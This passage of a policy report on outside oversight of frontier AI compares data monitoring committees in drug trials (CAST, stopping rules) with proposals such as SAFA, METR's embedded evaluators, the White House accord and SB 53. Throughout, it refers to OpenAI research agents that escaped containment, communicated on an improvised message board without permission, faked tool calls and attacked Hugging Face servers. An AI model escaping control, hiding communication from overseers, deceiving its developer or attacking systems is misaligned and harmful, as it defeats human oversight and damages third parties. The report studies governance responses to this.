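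In May 2026 OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with Californian and European law. Not For Private Gain considers it a weaker version of the *Preparedness Framework*. The new framework omits the commitment to stop developing a Critical model, and it largely applies to models OpenAI releases, not those it uses internally. The critics fear that OpenAI will take the promises it made only in the older document less seriously.

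OpenAI responds that the committee has real authority and uses it. Kolter said in 2025 that the agreements with the two states largely confirmed powers the committee already had. Under the California memorandum, directors who sit on both boards must take yearly training on their separate duties. When the OpenAI Foundation appointed Christiano, it said its governance was stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions".

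Some outside opinion supports the company. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) quotes Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, as saying the deal envisages a "pretty active role" for the committee. Among the critics, Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the final terms a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal, partly because they preserved the power to halt a release.

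Christiano's appointment partly addresses the complaint about overlapping boards, although he and Kolter could still be outnumbered on the committee. It does not address the lack of disclosure. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the committee knew about the agents' earlier escapes or approved the return to training in August and October.

OpenAI has to publish a yearly report on progress towards its mission, and the first was due around the end of October 2026. Not For Private Gain asked the company to use the report to explain when the committee had delayed models, what the committee had known before the break-in, and how large its staff and budget were. OpenAI could provide most of this information without revealing how its models work.

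## The committees that can end a drug trial

A data monitoring committee follows the results of a clinical trial while the trial runs, but can only recommend that the sponsor (the company or agency responsible for the trial) end it. It has less formal power than OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. Even so, data monitoring committees have stopped trials of drugs that doctors were already prescribing.

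Some trials have had data monitoring committees since the early 1960s. In 1967 outside advisers to the National Institutes of Health formally recommended them, reasoning that someone had to check the results as they came in to protect patients, but that the people running a trial could not be fully objective about those results. The FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), which the agency still listed as a draft in July 2026, strongly recommends a committee when patients risk death or serious illness. FDA rules require one only for emergency research that an IRB allows to go ahead without every patient's consent.

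### Who sits on the committee and what it sees

The sponsor usually appoints the committee's members, sometimes together with the trial's steering committee. Most are doctors who specialise in the disease, and at least one should be a statistician. The sponsor pays them, but they should have no other continuing financial tie to it or its direct competitors, and no other role in the trial. The FDA also advises against choosing people with strong views on the treatment. But it warns against defining independence too strictly, because the most knowledgeable researchers have often worked with others in their field.

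In many trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking the drug and who is taking a placebo. The sponsor should not see results by treatment group either. A separate statistician prepares those results and presents them to the committee in a closed session. The sponsor may attend an open session on matters such as recruitment and dropouts. An IRB generally sees only figures that combine the groups.

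The committee needs separate figures for the drug and placebo groups because a single death often reveals little. If an elderly patient in a trial has a heart attack, the drug may have caused it, or it may have happened anyway. The committee can tell only by checking whether heart attacks are more common in the drug group than in the placebo group.

Early results are kept from everyone else because they can ruin a trial. Doctors who hear that one treatment is slightly ahead may stop enrolling patients or switch them to it. Skovlund (1998) wrote in *Interim Analyses of Survival Data in Cancer Clinical Trials* that many trials had ended early because recruitment stopped after interim results came out. A sponsor who knew the results could also change the trial's design to favour its product.

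### Why sponsors usually follow the advice

The committee usually recommends that the trial continue as planned. If it recommends stopping, the sponsor makes the final decision. The FDA does not estimate how often sponsors follow such advice, but they have good reason to, because a sponsor who has not seen the results for each group is in a weak position to dispute the committee's reading of them.

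The sponsor would also find it hard to reject a safety warning quietly. It must investigate whether it has to report the finding to the FDA, and the FDA asks to be told about every safety recommendation even when the finding itself doesn't have to be reported. The FDA may also request the committee's records after the trial. If the sponsor continued the trial and more patients died, it would have to explain that decision to the agency whose approval it needs to sell the drug.

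### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

A heart attack can leave the heart prone to extra beats. Survivors who have many of them are more likely to die suddenly, and *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that the extra beats can develop into a fatal rhythm. Drugs that suppressed the extra beats therefore seemed likely to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), sponsored by a US government institute, tested whether they did.

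Enrolment began in June 1987, with a target of 4,400 patients. Doctors first checked whether encainide, flecainide or a third drug, moricizine, suppressed a patient's extra beats. Only patients who responded entered the comparison, and doctors randomly assigned them to the drug or a placebo.

The committee met on 11 April 1989. By then, after an average of about ten months of treatment, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo. The committee recommended stopping both drugs, and the trial's leaders did so. Accounts differ slightly on what these first figures covered. In Pink Sheet's *Bristol-Myers' Enkaid, Riker's Tambocor Will Be Indicated Only for Life-Threatening Arrhythmias*, the chairman of the steering committee described them as "deaths or non-fatal cardiac arrests". In the final count, which covered only deaths, 63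 of 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) and 26 of 743 on a placebo (3.5%) had died, according to Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991). That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated.

No single hospital could easily have noticed this. The trial had 27 centres, according to Wiki Journal Club, so an average centre saw about two deaths on the drugs and one on a placebo. Earlier drug company data on more than 3,000 patients had not shown the danger either. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, an article on the interim results, suggests that the drugs may have had an effect specific to the kind of patient in CAST.

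The result quickly changed practice. Two weeks after the committee met, the trial's leaders presented the findings at a press conference, and the manufacturers had to restrict the drugs' labels to life-threatening arrhythmias. The American College of Cardiology (2010) concluded that doctors should no longer treat such patients solely to suppress mild extra beats. The researchers continued to test moricizine in a second trial, which also ended early. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial: First CAST ... Then CAST-II* reports that patients taking it had too many cardiac deaths in the first two weeks and that there was little chance of showing a long-term benefit.

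Some cardiologists think the reaction went too far. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* argues that guidelines extended the warning to related drugs and other kinds of heart disease without relevant data. *Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias* adds that doctors turned to another class of drugs with serious side effects of its own. Both criticisms concern how others applied the result, and neither casts doubt on the committee's decision to protect the trial's patients.

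### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

Researchers usually judge a difference between treatments by its p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the treatments were equally good. By convention, they accept a difference as real if the p-value is below 5%. If they analyze the data only once, at the end of the trial, this threshold gives a false alarm in 5% of trials where the treatments are equally good.

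A committee that applies the same 5% test at every meeting gives chance more opportunities to mislead it. In *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, Pocock (1978) calculated the probability of at least one false alarm:

| Looks at the data | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |

Five tests on separate groups of patients would give a chance of at least one false positive of 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The chance is lower for five looks at one trial because each look includes the patients from the previous ones.

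*Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) illustrates the problem with a simulated trial of two equally good treatments. About 41% of the way through, 45 of 143 patients on one treatment had done well, compared with 29 of 143 on the other, which gave a p-value of 0.042. By the end, the gap was still 16 patients, but the groups were much larger and the p-value was 0.212. A committee using the 5% test could have stopped the trial early and recommended a treatment that was no better.

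When Pocock surveyed cancer trials in the 1970s, 33 of 40 teams had analysed their results before the trial ended, but 22 of the 38 that answered a question about stopping rules had none. He proposed using a stricter significance threshold at every analysis. For five analyses, the threshold is 0.0158, which keeps the overall false alarm rate at 5%.

### Reading a result against the O'Brien–Fleming thresholds

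The O'Brien–Fleming rule also keeps the overall rate at 5%, but is very strict at first and relaxes as evidence accumulates. For five equally spaced looks, it requires a difference of at least this many standard errors (a measure of how much the difference varies by chance) at look k:

2.04 × √(5/k)

The textbook chapter *Sequential methods and trial protocols* gives the corresponding p-values:

| Look | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
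|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0158 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.0158 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 0.0158 | 0.0085 |
| 4 | 0.0158 | 0.0228 |
| 5 | 0.0158 | 0.0417 |

If the p-value is 0.01 at the third look, the committee would consider stopping the trial under Pocock's rule but would continue it under O'Brien–Fleming, because 0.01 is above the O'Brien–Fleming threshold of 0.0085. At the fourth look, the same p-value would be below both thresholds.

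A simple comparison of the deaths reported from CAST in April 1989 gives a p-value of roughly 0.0001. CAST had its own monitoring plan, but this result would have crossed the threshold of the five-look O'Brien–Fleming rule at any look except the first. Committees also usually require less proof to stop a trial for harm than for benefit.

Skovlund applied both rules to a completed breast cancer trial of the drug tamoxifen, as if a committee had planned three looks at the data. After four years, 22 of 140 patients on tamoxifen had relapsed, compared with 34 of 126 without it. The p-value was 0.0114, and Pocock's rule would have stopped the trial. The stricter O'Brien–Fleming rule would have continued it until the seventh year, when the p-value was 0.0001. Waiting would have provided much stronger evidence, but patients in the comparison group would have gone without an effective drug for longer.

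Committees treat the thresholds as guides and also consider other evidence. In April 1981 the committee for a trial of a beta-blocker, another heart drug, recommended continuing even though a similar drug had succeeded elsewhere. The trial's own results had not crossed the threshold. All its patients were also at least six months past their heart attacks, and there was no evidence that starting the treatment so late would help them.

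### Exaggerated effects and a public dispute

A trial is most likely to stop early for benefit when chance has made the treatment look better than it is. In a simulation from *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, the true effect was 0.35, but the average estimate from trials that found a significant benefit was 0.53, about 50% too high. Early stopping also leaves less information about side effects, particular groups of patients and how long a benefit lasts.

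Stopping a trial early does not always exaggerate the treatment's benefit. Ciolino and colleagues describe a Brazilian trial of a procedure to remove blood clots after a stroke. It stopped after 174 of a planned 690 patients had completed follow-up, with an odds ratio of 2.24 in favour of the procedure. When the researchers included all 221 patients who had joined by then, the ratio was 2.28. This is only modest reassurance, since most of the patients were in both analyses.

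Committees and sponsors can also disagree about what the data show. In March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine had been 79% effective in a US trial. The monitoring committee warned the company and the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, a government agency, that the announcement might have relied on outdated data. The agency made the warning public within a day, and the company published a revised figure of 76% later that week.

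The correction was small, and the dispute was about how AstraZeneca had described the results, not whether the trial should stop. But the committee could complain to a government agency. If it could have complained only to AstraZeneca, the public might not have heard about the problem.

### Which features do the work

The committee and sponsor agree on a charter before the first interim analysis, ideally before any patient joins. It sets out when the committee will meet, what it will see and what it may recommend. The charter makes it harder for a sponsor to complain that a rule has just been invented, as a NASA manager did the night before the Challenger accident. Researchers who follow the guideline *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* report their interim analyses and stopping rules, so outsiders can compare the plan with what happened.

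The committee also sees the detailed results itself, so it need not rely on a summary from the people whose work it is checking. In CAST it could count deaths, which are harder to dispute than a judgement about whether a risk is acceptable. The placebo group showed how many deaths to expect without the drugs. The members had no product to defend, although the sponsor's role in choosing and paying them remains a weakness.

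It is hard to tell how much each feature contributes because they normally occur together. CAST is also a famous success, so it cannot show how often committees stop trials too late or end useful ones by mistake.

| Question | Data monitoring committees |
|---|---|
| Scope | Trials whose sponsors set up a committee, which FDA rules seldom require. |
| Information | Results by treatment group while the trial runs. |
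| Judgement | Doctors and statisticians use thresholds agreed in advance, along with other evidence. |
| Escalation | The committee advises the sponsor, which may have to report safety findings to the FDA. |
| Authority | The committee recommends, and the sponsor decides. |
| Independence | The sponsor usually appoints and pays the members, who should have no other stake in the trial. |

AI developers' safety frameworks set some thresholds in advance, but AI development generally has no agreed way to count harms and no disinterested group that sees unfiltered results during the work. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that chief executives usually keep substantial discretion over whether to proceed. Two proposals would fill part of the gap. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends capability thresholds at which work must stop until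 safeguards are in place, and *Who Can Say No?* (2026) would give the power to stop specified work to someone the developer cannot dismiss.

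## The proposed standards body for frontier AI and other voluntary oversight

In 2026 the largest American AI companies proposed or accepted several kinds of outside oversight that no law required. The most ambitious plan came from Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind and was its chief executive. On 14 July he published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which asked the United States to create a standards body to test the most capable models before release. He modelled the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokers at the industry's expense. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, oversees FINRA.

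### How Hassabis's standards body would work

The body would choose benchmarks (standard tests of what a model can do) and set thresholds on them. A model that reached the thresholds would count as frontier, regardless of its country of origin or whether its developer let others download it. Other models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt.

Developers would share each frontier model for review "up to 30 days before release". The body would test it for dangerous abilities in fields such as cybersecurity and biology, with help from federal agencies and national laboratories where national security was at stake. It could also test for deception and attempts to get around safeguards. Companies would take part voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

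The companies would be consulted on the first tests, which would make it easier to prepare a model to pass them. Hassabis recognised this problem and wants the body to eventually write tests the companies have not seen.

As worded, 30 days is a maximum, so a company might comply by sending a model a few days before launch. The review also covers only models that a company is about to release, which is a larger gap because it leaves out research models like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Hassabis also suggested that the body could coordinate a slowdown in development, but he did not explain who would make that decision or what would happen to a company that refused.

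Hassabis wrote that the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. TechCentral, a South African news site, described a board with an independent majority, but Hassabis did not promise one in his text. An independent majority would be a much stronger safeguard, because a few independent members could always be outvoted.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objected to the voluntary stage. He said that comparable international bodies in finance had worked because countries and banks faced real consequences for ignoring them. TechCentral quoted him as saying, "Voluntary compliance means the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard." Hassabis expects companies to volunteer partly because being classed as a frontier developer would carry prestige. Trying the tests out first also makes sense, since a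 compulsory test with many false alarms would block harmless models. But Hassabis gave no date for making the tests compulsory and did not say who would decide that they were ready, so the voluntary stage could last indefinitely.

The companies had a practical reason to want agreed tests. In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, placed two new Anthropic models under export controls after Amazon researchers got around a safeguard on one of them. Anthropic had to disable both models worldwide for two weeks, and complained that the negotiations to restore them had followed no rules. A standards body would make such decisions more predictable, but the government would keep the power to act outside it.

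### From the proposal to the Standards Authority

The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the proposal within a day. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, preferred a federal agency that could block a release from the start, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026). Anthropic still joined Google and OpenAI in a working group that met several times from July, as etnet's *Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026) reported. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

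The companies first asked for federal oversight, as Stan (2026) noted in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. Sam Altman of OpenAI said they must set up a standards body even if the government did not support one. By late September they were planning to do so without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

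This weakens the comparison with FINRA. Fortune (2026) reports that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations, and cites a Bloomberg report that the SEC would oversee the AI body too. Without that backing, SAFA could bind only companies that agreed to obey it. A contract would give its decisions some force, but the companies have not announced one.

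SAFA's job may also be narrower than the one Hassabis described. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that SAFA would turn the founders' public safety promises into practical benchmarks and help developers test models before release. As of September, the founders had not decided whether SAFA would assess models itself. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation already assesses models, but people in the industry doubt that it has enough expertise or money.

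SAFA's founders approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser, about becoming chief executive, and contacted Arati Prabhakar, a former director of the White House science office, as a possible head. Krishnan had told the *Financial Times* that "there will not be an FDA for AI", so he would probably not have pushed for SAFA to become a licensing agency. Hassabis expected the industry to provide most of the money, but the founders have not published a budget.

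By early December 2026 SAFA did not appear to have opened. Hassabis had stepped down from running Google's AI work in August and planned to spend more time on policy. On 4 December he backed a separate set of principles that King Charles III presented to AI executives at Buckingham Palace, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). One principle is that developers and deployers should share responsibility for foreseeable harms. The principles are not meant to shape future regulation, and the article mentions no body that would judge whether companies follow them.

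### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down. He committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with lasting, employee-level access to a developer. Altman called this "a great idea" the same day and promised that OpenAI would do it too.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explained that it cannot publish everything relevant to its models' safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help attackers. Evaluators can examine the withheld information and publish their conclusions. The company announced on 15 October that it had begun giving this access to METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in.

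Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data or legally privileged material. They normally cannot see the models' architecture either, because evaluators may also work for competitors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details when there is a strong enough reason.

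METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can remove only information in narrow categories set in advance. If METR thinks a cut goes too far, it can object publicly without revealing what was removed. OpenAI gave METR weaker rights in the Hugging Face investigation.

According to Reuters, Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought much more control over publication because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Their concern has some basis, since METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either incident.

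Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report, and needs approval to publish. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators who depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it is hard to see how such a large business partner as Accenture can be fully independent.

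Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, although it admits the comparison is imperfect. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks the comparison is unfavorable to the company. Large banks have teams of examiners and decades of experience with the process, while six people at Anthropic would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He is probably right that the six will miss things, but they should still learn far more than the three investigators who spent six days at OpenAI.

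Bank examiners also work for a regulator that can penalise the bank. The announced terms give METR no power to halt a training run, an evaluation or a release. If METR found a serious danger, it could warn management and publish its findings, but publication would be too slow if agents were already attacking another company's servers. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says that evaluators "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". These would include a duty to fix the problems evaluators find and a way to tell affected outsiders about failed safety checks.

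OpenAI had not presented its own plan by 19 October, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI wrote in a post that month that it was "actively finalizing contracts" with outside assessors. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC article, reports that OpenAI had dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

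The dismissals, whatever the reason for them, could make embedded evaluators less useful. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were "afraid to speak". An evaluator at OpenAI in June might have recognised the agents' use of an improvised message board as a serious warning, but only if someone had mentioned the board or the evaluator had found it in the records. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff privately. That would help if employees trusted the company not to punish them for what they said.

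### The White House accord

On 29 September the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It asks each company to do four things:

- monitor its models' capabilities during training and deployment;
- give an internal team the power to verify its controls;
- submit to an independent outside auditor;
- have a committee of its board oversee the process.

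The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, according to People Matters. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical newsletter article, notes that the 308-word document uses "should" throughout and contains no deadlines, named auditors or penalties.

The accord covers training as well as release, so in principle it would apply to a research model like the one in the Hugging Face break-in. But OpenAI already had internal monitoring, outside testers and a safety committee of directors at the time. To prevent a similar failure, the accord would need to specify what an auditor can see, which warnings must reach that committee, and how quickly someone must act on them.

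The accord may still have some practical value. An employee whose company has no outside auditor can now point to a promise that its leader signed at the White House. The signatories also acknowledged that the measures may eventually belong in law, and lawmakers would then have a starting point that the companies have already accepted.

### What Meta's Oversight Board can teach AI companies

Meta's Oversight Board can make content moderation decisions that bind the company. Two of its members, Yoshino and Lemos, argue in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (2026) that AI companies should create independent bodies with similar powers.

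They think such a body must be able to make some decisions that bind the company. The company should also have to respond publicly to advice it is free to reject. To prevent retaliation, the body needs funding that the company cannot withdraw, and members who serve fixed terms and can be removed only for cause. It should control its own membership and draw members from different parts of the world.

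The body also needs standards that the company cannot change whenever they become inconvenient. The Oversight Board, for example, uses international human rights law as well as Meta's own rules. Finally, the body should publish reasons for its decisions, so that outsiders can criticise them and later decisions can build on them.

Yoshino and Lemos report that the board has issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. This count can include minor changes and changes Meta would have made anyway.

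The Oversight Board's binding decisions are better evidence of its power, but they concern whether particular content stays up or comes down. Delaying a major model could cost a developer far more than restoring a post costs Meta. Axon also followed its board's advice more readily when it had little to lose. The Oversight Board's record therefore does not show that a company would obey an order to stop a valuable model. The board's legal standards would also need technical additions, since human rights law does not specify how reliably a model must stay within its authorised scope.

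Yoshino and Lemos apply their criteria to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, the outside body that can appoint a majority of the company's directors. They praise it as innovative but criticise its secrecy, its trustees' one-year terms and shareholders' power to override it. They also cite another board member, Suzanne Nossel, who objects that Anthropic's "constitution" for its Claude models has no means of enforcement. The document sets out how the models should behave, so an outside body could use it as a standard if the company could not rewrite it during a dispute.

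METR's arrangement with Anthropic already includes independent funding and published findings. Requiring Anthropic to answer METR's recommendations publicly, with reasons, would be a modest addition. The company would keep control of its models, and outsiders could see which warnings it had rejected.

The answers to the six questions differ more between these schemes than the shared word "independent" suggests.

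| Question | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA as planned | METR at Anthropic | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Frontier models before release. | The founders' safety promises and help with testing. | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. | Models in training and deployment at the companies that signed. |
| Information | The model itself, up to 30 days before release. | Undecided, since SAFA may not assess models itself. | Most of what Anthropic's risk teams see. | No clear minimum for what auditors may see. |
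| Judgement | Technical experts using regularly updated tests. | Benchmarks that do not yet exist. | Six specialists with a very large amount to read. | Each company's internal team and auditor. |
| Escalation | Unclear before testing becomes compulsory. | Unknown. | To management, and to the public through METR's reports. | To a committee of the company's board. |
| Authority | None at first, but later a failed test could block a US release. | Only what companies agree to accept. | No power to halt work. | No legal force. |
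| Independence | Mostly industry money, with federal oversight. | Three founders that it would also check. | No company funding, but Anthropic chose METR. | An outside auditor alongside the company's own staff and directors. |

### Capture by those who pay

Many critics expect that a body that depends on AI companies will become too friendly to them. The industry would fund the standards body, and Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Even an evaluator that takes no money may soften its criticism to keep its access. METR acknowledged this pressure after investigating the Hugging Face break-in.

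Hassabis replies that the body needs a lot of money to hire good researchers and run large tests, and that most of it will probably have to come from the industry. Data monitoring committees show that people paid by a sponsor can still give it unwelcome advice. But drug sponsors answer to the FDA, while SAFA's founders would not answer to any regulator. Funding that companies could not withdraw after an unwelcome decision would reduce the pressure on SAFA, though it would not give SAFA power to enforce its decisions.

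Elon Musk has suggested that leading American and Chinese developers test one another's models. Competitors have the necessary expertise and little reason to be lenient. But they may exaggerate a rival's faults, and few companies would want to show a competitor their best unreleased model.

### A barrier to rivals

AI Central argues that the accord could protect the companies that signed it from competition. They already have safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight. If Congress turned the accord into law, smaller competitors and developers of freely downloadable models would have to pay to build the same structures. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has described the large companies' safety campaign as an attempt to create a "moat" around their business.

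Hassabis's exemption for models below the frontier answers part of this objection. A university or startup would have no new costs until its model reached the threshold. But at that point it would also become a serious competitor, and it might have to pass tests that the largest companies had helped to write. A board with a genuinely independent majority could protect newcomers from unfair tests, and the larger companies could pay for testing smaller developers' models.

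Exempting every small company would not work, because a model's danger does not depend on the size of its developer. Review before release is especially important for downloadable models, since developers cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. Chinese companies publish many such models, and Hassabis did not explain how an American body would persuade those companies to submit to its tests.

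### Meta's case for company responsibility

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards. According to ETV Bharat, Meta thinks each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products. Nvidia's Jensen Huang sees safety as an engineering problem that companies should solve themselves, and worries that regulation would slow innovation.

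This argument has some merit. A company's engineers know its systems best and can usually act faster than an outside body. A shared standard could also make every company repeat the same mistake, or let a developer blame the standards body for approving a model that later caused harm.

But a company's mistakes can harm others. OpenAI decided how to contain its agents, and they attacked Hugging Face. Competition adds to the problem, because a developer that delays a model alone may lose customers to one that does not. Hassabis wants a shared body partly because he thinks the race between companies is outpacing their understanding of the technology. Under outside review, a company can still be liable for a model that has passed a test. Zuckerberg and Huang both signed the White House accord, so they have accepted an outside auditor, at least in principle.

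## Laws on audits, incident reports and blocking a model

The main argument for legislation is that a developer can leave a voluntary scheme when it becomes inconvenient. By the end of 2026, three American states had passed laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later. Illinois enacted SB 315 in the summer of 2026. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes the three laws as focused on transparency and reporting, with few direct restrictions on developing or releasing models. New York's legislature originally voted to forbid the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed that ban.

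### What a developer must report

SB 53, reproduced in the legal database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. If they make a material change to it, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

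California's attorney general can sue a large developer that breaks its own framework, for up to $1 million per violation. Each penalty is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for OpenAI. The law makes a company's promises enforceable but lets the company decide what to promise. OpenAI left its commitment to stop developing a Critical model out of the *Frontier Governance Framework*, so the state may be unable to enforce that commitment.

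Developers must also report any "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. SB 53 recognises four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without permission, or alters or steals them, and a person dies or is injured.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
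- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model that helps with a weapon of mass destruction, escapes human control, or commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision.

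The Hugging Face break-in probably does not meet this definition. It was a cyberattack by unsupervised agents, but no injuries or damage close to $1 billion have been reported. The deception category might apply, because some agents faked tool calls during a test designed to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI. However, the state would still have to show that the deception materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) calls the bar for reporting high, although its summary of the law leaves out the deception category. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to consider adding loss-of-control incidents "such as the Hugging Face attack" to the definition, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). His order suggests that the existing wording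 does not clearly cover them.

The public may never learn whether OpenAI filed a report, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary, but with the information anonymised and combined. Secrecy could keep useful details from attackers and may make companies more candid, but it also prevents an outsider who knows about an incident from checking whether the company reported it.

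New York and Illinois allow 72 hours to report a critical safety incident instead of 15 days, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). A shorter deadline would have changed little in July, because OpenAI disclosed its role a day after discovering it, and by then the attack had been over for a week. The warnings of May and June were more useful, but OpenAI had no duty to report an improvised message board as a critical safety incident when it had harmed nobody.

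SB 53 also gives the state some information about work inside a company. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule of their own. Their frameworks must also cover internal use, including the risk that a model will get around oversight. The law therefore applies even to a research model that nobody plans to sell, if it is large enough. But the state receives only a summary of the company's own assessment, which will probably leave out any warning that the company has misjudged.

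### What an employee may disclose, and to whom

In May 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. The agreement also barred them from disclosing that it existed. Altman apologised and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and the company released former employees from the terms. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign, published an open letter that June with 12 other current and former employees of AI companies. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, but many of the dangers that worried them were legal.

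The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies the same gap in California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report violations of the law but not those who report a danger to public safety. SB 53 fills part of that gap by protecting "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may disclose a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. They need only reasonable cause to believe the information.

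The employee may report the problem to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct it. The company may not prevent the disclosure by contract or punish the employee for it. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. A court can grant temporary relief during the case and award legal fees to an employee who wins.

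Large developers must also provide an internal channel for employees to report concerns anonymously. They must update the employee every month on what they are doing about the report, and share reports at least quarterly with officers and directors, except any the employee has accused. OpenAI should already have had such a channel when its agents began using the message board, because the law took effect in January. A concern reported through it in late June could still have taken until September to reach the directors.

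A staff member on call at OpenAI on 27 June would probably count as a covered employee under SB 53. It is less clear whether the law would have fully protected that person for reporting to the attorney general. The employee might have struggled to show reasonable cause to believe that agents exchanging messages without permission posed a danger on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but might have found it easier to argue that OpenAI was breaking its own framework. An engineer on another team who noticed the same messages might have no protection under SB 53, because assessing such risks was not part of that engineer's job.

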